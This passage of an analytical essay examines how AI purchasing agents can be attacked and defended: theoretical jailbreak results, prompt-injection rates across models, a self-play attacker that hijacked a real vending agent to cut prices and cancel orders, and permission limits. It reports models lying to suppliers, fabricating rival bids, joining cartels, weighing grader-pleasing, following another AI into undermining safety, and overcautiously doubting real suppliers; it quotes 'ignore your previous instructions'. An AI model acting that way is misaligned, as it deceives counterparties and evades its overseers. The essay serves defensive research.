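An attacker picks sentences that the bad component would be likely to write and the good one wouldn't. Each multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β or more, so a handful can overcome a tiny α. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million and 4.9 if it is one in a billion. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer therefore adds less than a sentence and a half to the attack. Having the model write a thousand answers and show only the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

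Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model. Since nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger after alignment training than before. Training may therefore make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt, though Wolf and colleagues present this only as a conjecture.

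The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every prompt is strong. Suppose a model reveals the firm's price ceiling once in a million conversations through a random slip, and is careful again in the next sentence. There may be no lasting bad component behind the slip, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee that some prompt will bring it back. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing groups of agents over long periods, leaves this condition out when it summarizes the theorem as covering any behavior to which the base model gives positive probability. It concludes more cautiously that training and filtering make attacks harder but can't guarantee safety by themselves.

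The theorem also covers only models whose weights and internal workings stay fixed during use, and it concerns the next sentence, not a long plan. Most importantly for sellers, a prompt can exist without being easy to find. Wolf and colleagues found theirs by retraining a copy of the model, which a seller can do only with access to the model's weights or to a service for retraining it.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide the prompt, rather than the model, into parts. One part is a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and the other is the wording around it, which is all the attacker can change. They prove a lower bound on the chance of a successful jailbreak, but much of the result depends on their assumption that alignment training leaves harmful answers among the model's possible outputs. They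 also show that training can still help, since changing the training objective to steer harmful requests toward safe answers cut the average success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 42% to 37%.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether outside filters could remove the harmful outputs that remain after training. As they gave the filters more computing power, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then leveled off above zero for every model. But they identified harm mainly by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

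A result from cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt that security outside the model is enough. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that a model can be built to share a secret key with an attacker, whose prompts then draw out harmful answers while looking innocent to any efficient filter. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An ordinary model may have no such key, but the result means that a filter with much less computing power than the model can't be safe for every possible model, and so can't always replace good judgment in the model itself. A spending cap avoids this problem because it limits the payment without interpreting the message.

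### Opponents that nobody can beat

If alignment had to hold against every opponent, it would depend on a problem that researchers have failed to solve for years. Nicholas Carlini, whose adaptive attacks helped break most of 12 recent defenses, warned alignment researchers about this in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His field had started with a picture of a cat that a classifier labeled as guacamole after a change too small for people to notice. More than 9,000 papers later, the field had made very little progress in preventing such errors.

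Carlini described a defense that had appeared at a leading security conference. When its designers attacked it, the classifier's accuracy went up, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. This happened in a field where testers can find mistakes almost automatically. Language is harder, he said, because nobody can write down a function that identifies every answer explaining how to build a bomb. He agreed that text might be easier to defend because it offers attackers fewer options than images do, but he worried that nobody could tell whether a defense worked.

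He advised alignment researchers to make sure their problem isn't one that includes all of adversarial examples, "because if it is, you're going to lose." The best-protected models have since become much harder to break, so he may have been too pessimistic about narrow safeguards that developers work hard on. But his advice is a good reason to require only that an agent's values withstand opponents with a stated budget. He still recommended attacking models as a test, because a failure that a determined attacker can't produce is very unlikely to happen by chance.

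An older rule in alignment research is that developers should never end up facing a superhuman opponent. Arbital distinguishes security that stops a little brother from reading one's files, security that stops major governments, and security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want, and treats the last as unobtainable. The first line of defense should therefore be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Pope also wants such an AI, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard it is to train one, and so about how suspicious developers have to be during training.

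A developer can apply this rule to its own models but not to other developers' models. The chair-buying firm may run its agent on a cheap model and meet sellers who use much stronger ones, as some buyers did in Anthropic's office market. As the strongest models improve, the gap between a cheap buying agent and the best sales agent may grow, however well the buying agent is aligned. Although the firm can't control which models sellers use, it can limit how much they could gain by outwitting its agent.

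## What training against hostile agents does to a model

The obvious way to prepare a buying agent for hostile sellers is to train it against them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 this kind of training but left it out of the next version, Opus 4.8, because the training had unwelcome side effects.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.8 system card (May 2026) that it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and then "discovered that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty."

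Without the training, the model was easier to scam and worse at getting good deals from other agents. Andon Labs ran both versions in its vending-machine simulation. Opus 4.8, the version without the training, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

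Honesty improved at the same time. Andon Labs found none of the lying it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels. In Anthropic's tests, overconfidence fell tenfold from Opus 4.7, and cases in which the model's private reasoning would mislead a reader about its output fell by more than half. Opus 4.8 was also the first Claude model that never misreported flawed results in a test for such misreporting.

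Results on prompt injection were mostly worse. The figures below are for models that reasoned at length and had no outside safeguards.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, chance of a break within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, success per attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use, success per attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
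| Computer use, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 50.0% (7 of 14) |
| Browser use, success per attempt | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Browser use, environments broken within 10 attempts | 78.3% | 62.8% |

The largest loss was in computer use, where attacks broke seven scenarios instead of one. In coding, attacks succeeded three times as often per attempt but broke about the same number of scenarios. Opus 4.8 did better only in the browser tests. That comparison favors it because professional attackers had developed those injections against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the other models.

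### What two versions can show about cause

Anthropic says it monitors how different kinds of training affect alignment, so its finding about dishonesty may rest on more than a comparison of two finished models. But the system card doesn't describe any such evidence, and the comparison alone can't establish the cause. Opus 4.8 was a general upgrade, with better coding and office skills, so Anthropic had clearly changed other things too. Some of the gains in honesty were in how the model reported on its own code, where no adversarial agent was involved.

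The drop in business performance also has more than one possible cause. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished the simulated year with $2,992, 73% less than Opus 4.7's $10,937. At the lower "High" setting, the figures were $5,787 and $7,971, a gap of only 27%. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 forgot things at the highest setting, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and so had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run, and neither problem seems to reflect a weakness against scammers.

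The injection results are the hardest to attribute, and Anthropic doesn't link them to the removed training. It says that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, and considers this a better balance even though the model is somewhat less robust. A general fall in suspicion might explain both changes. In tests of harmful computer tasks, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of requests, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7, largely because it was more willing to start work without asking what the task was for. But it refused malicious coding requests more often than Opus 4.7 did, so it hadn't become more trusting everywhere.

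Anthropic describes the business training and the training against adversarial agents together, so outsiders can't tell which encouraged dishonesty. Anthropic hasn't published what it rewarded, but if the business training rewarded profit, it seems the more likely cause. A model can raise profit by giving a supplier a false quote to get a lower price, whereas it can spot another agent's false quote without giving one itself. A developer could test this by training four models from the same starting point: one with the business training, one with the training against adversarial agents, one with both and one with neither. Repeating each run several times would measure chance variation.

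It is also not certain why Opus 4.8 behaved better. Andon Labs thought it usually turned down unethical deals to avoid punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons. Anthropic also found that, in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 considered pleasing a grader by doing something other than what the task intended. Anthropic saw no sign that this made the model's outward behavior worse, but it agreed with a review by another of its models that there should ideally be better measurements of whether Opus 4.8 was behaving well only to satisfy its graders. If it was, its honesty might not last in a market where nobody punishes lies.

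### What later models did

If resisting scams required dishonesty, later models should have gained both or neither. The record is less tidy than that.

Lying to suppliers returned with Fable 5, released two weeks after Opus 4.8. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. But it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the competitive Vending-Bench Arena. Andon Labs also noticed that it refused to commit insurance fraud, and speculated that the model's limits depended less on how harmful an act was than on how easily someone could detect it.

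Opus 5, released in July, regained the resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic found that under 0.6% of attack attempts succeeded against it in coding and computer use, down from about 7% for Opus 4.8. It was also Anthropic's most aligned model so far on the company's automated audit, in which another model tests it in simulated situations. But TechRepublic reports that it made up rival bids when dealing with suppliers in Andon Labs' simulation.

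One explanation is that the audit and the simulation measure honesty toward different people. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 lists the same audit's dishonesty measures, and they concern users. They include whether the model deceives users, flatters them or falsely claims to have finished their work. A buying agent could do well on all of these and still lie to every seller it met. Its owner might even welcome the lies, but the sellers' agents would then receive the hostile inputs.

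At least one later model seems to have avoided the trade-off between honesty and business success. GPT-6 Astra holds the highest solo score in the simulation, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. This makes it unlikely that the two must conflict, though it doesn't show that training for both is easy.

### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a narrower approach. The company trained a model to attack other models so that it could use the attacks to make its products more robust.

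GPT-Red learned by self-play. OpenAI built a large set of realistic situations and specified for each one what the attacker controlled (for example, part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or a tool's output) and what counted as a successful attack. It then trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models at the same time. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing the original task, so a defender couldn't earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

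Training on a fixed set of attacks lowers the average loss A(D) on the distribution D they are drawn from. In self-play, D changes, because once the defenders can handle one kind of attack, the attacker gains little from it and has to find another. If the attacker always found the most damaging input within its budget, the average loss on its attacks would equal the worst-case loss W(B). No real attacker is that good, so the defenders become robust only to the kinds of attack their attacker can find.

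OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs of this kind, and GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. On a copy of an earlier public contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios.

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent from Andon Labs that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a close simulation of the agent, watching which tools the simulated agent called, and then sent its attack to the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A hostile seller could use the same method against a buying agent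 if it could build a good enough copy of the agent to practice on.

After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which present the attacker's text as the target model's own reasoning. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

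Results on an outside benchmark are much less impressive. Anthropic distinguishes direct injections, which come from a malicious user, from indirect ones, which come from third-party material such as a web page. Indirect injections are the main risk for a buying agent. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's indirect benchmark, at least one of 15 attempts broke GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, almost no improvement on 20.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI, however, reports that Sol scores above 97% on several of its own indirect tests, for developer tools and browsing.

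Both results could be correct. Gray Swan's attacks came from people, and the organizers kept those that worked on many different models. GPT-Red may have taught Sol to resist the attacks that GPT-Red tends to write, while leaving it vulnerable to some that people write. The defended Go programs similarly beat the attacks they knew but lost to newly trained attackers. OpenAI tested Sol in situations it had held out from training, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. A more informative test would be to freeze Sol, train a new attacker against it with the same amount of compute, and see how far the 0.05% rises.

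OpenAI reports that the training didn't affect the model's normal capabilities and that it ran dedicated tests for unnecessary refusals. It doesn't report testing honesty toward trading partners, where Anthropic found the damage. There is some reason to expect less of that damage here, because GPT-Red's defenders weren't rewarded for outwitting anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol did propose a price floor and then undercut it in the Vending-Bench Arena, but no evidence connects this to its training against injections.

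The variety of the attacks also seems to matter. Researchers reported in November 2026 that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack when those attacks were repetitive. One possible explanation is that the agent learns to spot familiar wording. If nine in ten training attacks contain a phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions", an agent can earn most of its reward by rejecting that phrase, and may start to treat text without it as safe. More copies of the same attack would then strengthen the habit. Self-play gives the attacker a reason to change its wording, but the attacker can still get stuck on variations of one idea.

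### How suspicious an agent should be

An agent can also become too suspicious. Fable 5.2 thought its vending suppliers might not be real, so it placed orders too small to qualify for the discounts. A filter that treats every unusual sentence as an attack will also block some honest sellers.

The right level of trust depends on the decision. Suppose a message is honest with probability q, that acting on it gains g if it is honest, and that acting on it loses ℓ if it isn't. The agent should act if

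q × g > (1 − q) × ℓ, or equivalently q > ℓ / (g + ℓ).

If the chair-buying agent would save $40 on a real offer and lose $900 on a fake one, it should buy only when it is about 96% sure the offer is real. If it could return the chairs and lose only $10 in postage, 20% would be enough. Training that makes a model equally wary of every message will therefore make it too trusting in the first case or too cautious in the second.

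Groups of agents face a further difficulty, because a member who disagrees may be lying or may be the only one who knows something important. Anthropic has run one experiment on detecting a lying source and another in which groups ignored a decisive fact that one member held. Training agents to distrust unusual claims might help them detect liars but also make them more likely to ignore such facts.

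A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose several agents are assessing a seller whose certificate has a 10% chance of having expired. One agent has looked it up and reports that it has expired. If such reports are right 95% of the time, whatever the truth, the chance that the certificate has expired rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%.

Now suppose the others think there is a one-in-five chance that the reporting agent is working for a rival seller, in which case it would claim this regardless of the facts. The probability of hearing the report is then 0.96 if the certificate has expired and 0.24 if it hasn't, so the chance that it has expired is

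(0.1 × 0.96) / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.24) = 31%.

A majority that would have rejected the seller now accepts it based on the same report. The agents' reasoning is reasonable, since liars would make the report less informative. But they could do better by spending a dollar to check the certificate than by adjusting how much they trust one another. Agents that can't check can only reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

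Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and behavior the company wants from its models, leaves most of this to Claude's judgment. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions from an agent that isn't its principal as information, not as orders. Claude should treat the agents it works with much as it would treat colleagues, with courtesy and reasonable good faith, but it should stay appropriately guarded and revise its opinion of them as it sees how they behave. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

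This policy seems sensible for a model that meets both teammates and swindlers, because no fixed level of suspicion would suit both. It also prohibits the false quotes that several Claude models gave their suppliers. But writing a policy doesn't ensure that a model follows it. To measure adherence, Anthropic had a model construct about 1,000 conversations around 40 areas of the constitution, and Opus 4.7 scored the answers. Opus 4.8 was best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15 measures. Anthropic says Opus 5 also scored particularly high on adherence, but it still fabricated bids in the vending simulation.

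The rule about instructions can fail too. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute examined Opus 4.8 in a separate set of simulated situations and found one clear case of seriously concerning behavior connected with undermining AI safety measures. In that case the model followed instructions from another AI system and did not start the misconduct itself.

### Relying less on the model

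A developer who can't train a model to be both shrewd and honest can instead leave it fewer decisions, most simply by narrowing its permissions. An agent that compares chairs doesn't need to send email, read the customer list or change its own instructions, and a message can't make it do what its software doesn't allow.

A stricter design permits only actions someone has approved in advance. The buying agent might be able to order from twenty known sellers, within a fixed price range, and do nothing else. A stranger's hidden instruction could still influence which of the twenty it chose, but couldn't make it pay anyone else. The drawback is that the firm misses good offers from new sellers, and finding those offers may have been its reason for using an agent.

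OpenAI's vending-machine attack shows that such limits protect the owner only if they are set well. GPT-Red didn't get any price below the machine's 50-cent minimum, but the same minimum applied to an item worth over $100, so the owner would still have lost nearly its whole value. A minimum based on each item's cost would have stopped two of the three attacks. The third attack canceled another customer's order, and stopping it would have required a different rule, such as accepting a cancellation only from the customer who placed the order.

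Many dangerous actions are too varied to list in advance, so developers use other models to judge them. In some products, Anthropic combines its probes for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both. If the probes miss 20% of attacks and the classifier misses 10%, then 2% succeed when the misses are independent, and 10% succeed when every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the probes. The average miss rates alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

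Outside safeguards also made up for only part of the robustness that Opus 4.8 had lost. Anthropic states that they close the gap with Opus 4.7 in practice, and this held in the browser tests, where attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 4.2% against Opus 4.7. But even with safeguards, Opus 4.8 was still clearly easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in coding (2.09% versus 0.43%) and computer use (5.11% versus 0.61%).

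A more ambitious alternative is to change the market in which the agents meet. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. Making each agent safe would then not be enough, so the paper proposes controlled markets with transaction rules, auditable records, and reputations that follow an agent from one deal to the next. Identity, certification and liability are central to this approach. These markets would replace an open environment, where the Australian government report advises treating any counterparty as a possible adversary, with something more like a stock exchange.

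For the chair-buying firm, verified identity would keep sellers from escaping a bad record, certification could keep out agents that lie to buyers in tests, and liability would make cheating less profitable. If a seller gains $1,900 from a fraud and has a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty above $38,000 makes the fraud lose money on average, but it deters only sellers who have that much to lose.

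The measures also create new targets. Once buyers trust certified sellers, dishonest sellers have a strong reason to get certified, and may design agents that behave well in the certifier's tests and lie afterward. The certifier then has to run adaptive tests and watch for changes after certification, much as a model's developer does. Sellers could also attack the reputation system with false reviews, or the identity system with stolen credentials. A market operator can put more money and expertise into these defenses than a small firm can, and can see patterns across thousands of deals. But if its defenses fail, every buyer in the market is exposed at once.

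Whether such measures meet the worst-case demand or only move it therefore depends on what they have to judge. A bank can check a payment limit by comparing two numbers, so moving the demand from a language model to the bank's code is a real gain. A classifier, a certifier or a human reviewer still has to interpret what an opponent wrote. Moving the demand to one of them may be worthwhile if they are harder to fool than the agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the demand will be met.

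Simple limits also reduce the need for training that might teach a model to deceive. Opus 4.8 lost over $9,000 on a worthless membership because it could pay a new supplier that much without asking. A rule capping first payments to any supplier at $200 unless a person approved more would have cut that loss by about 98% without making the model less honest.
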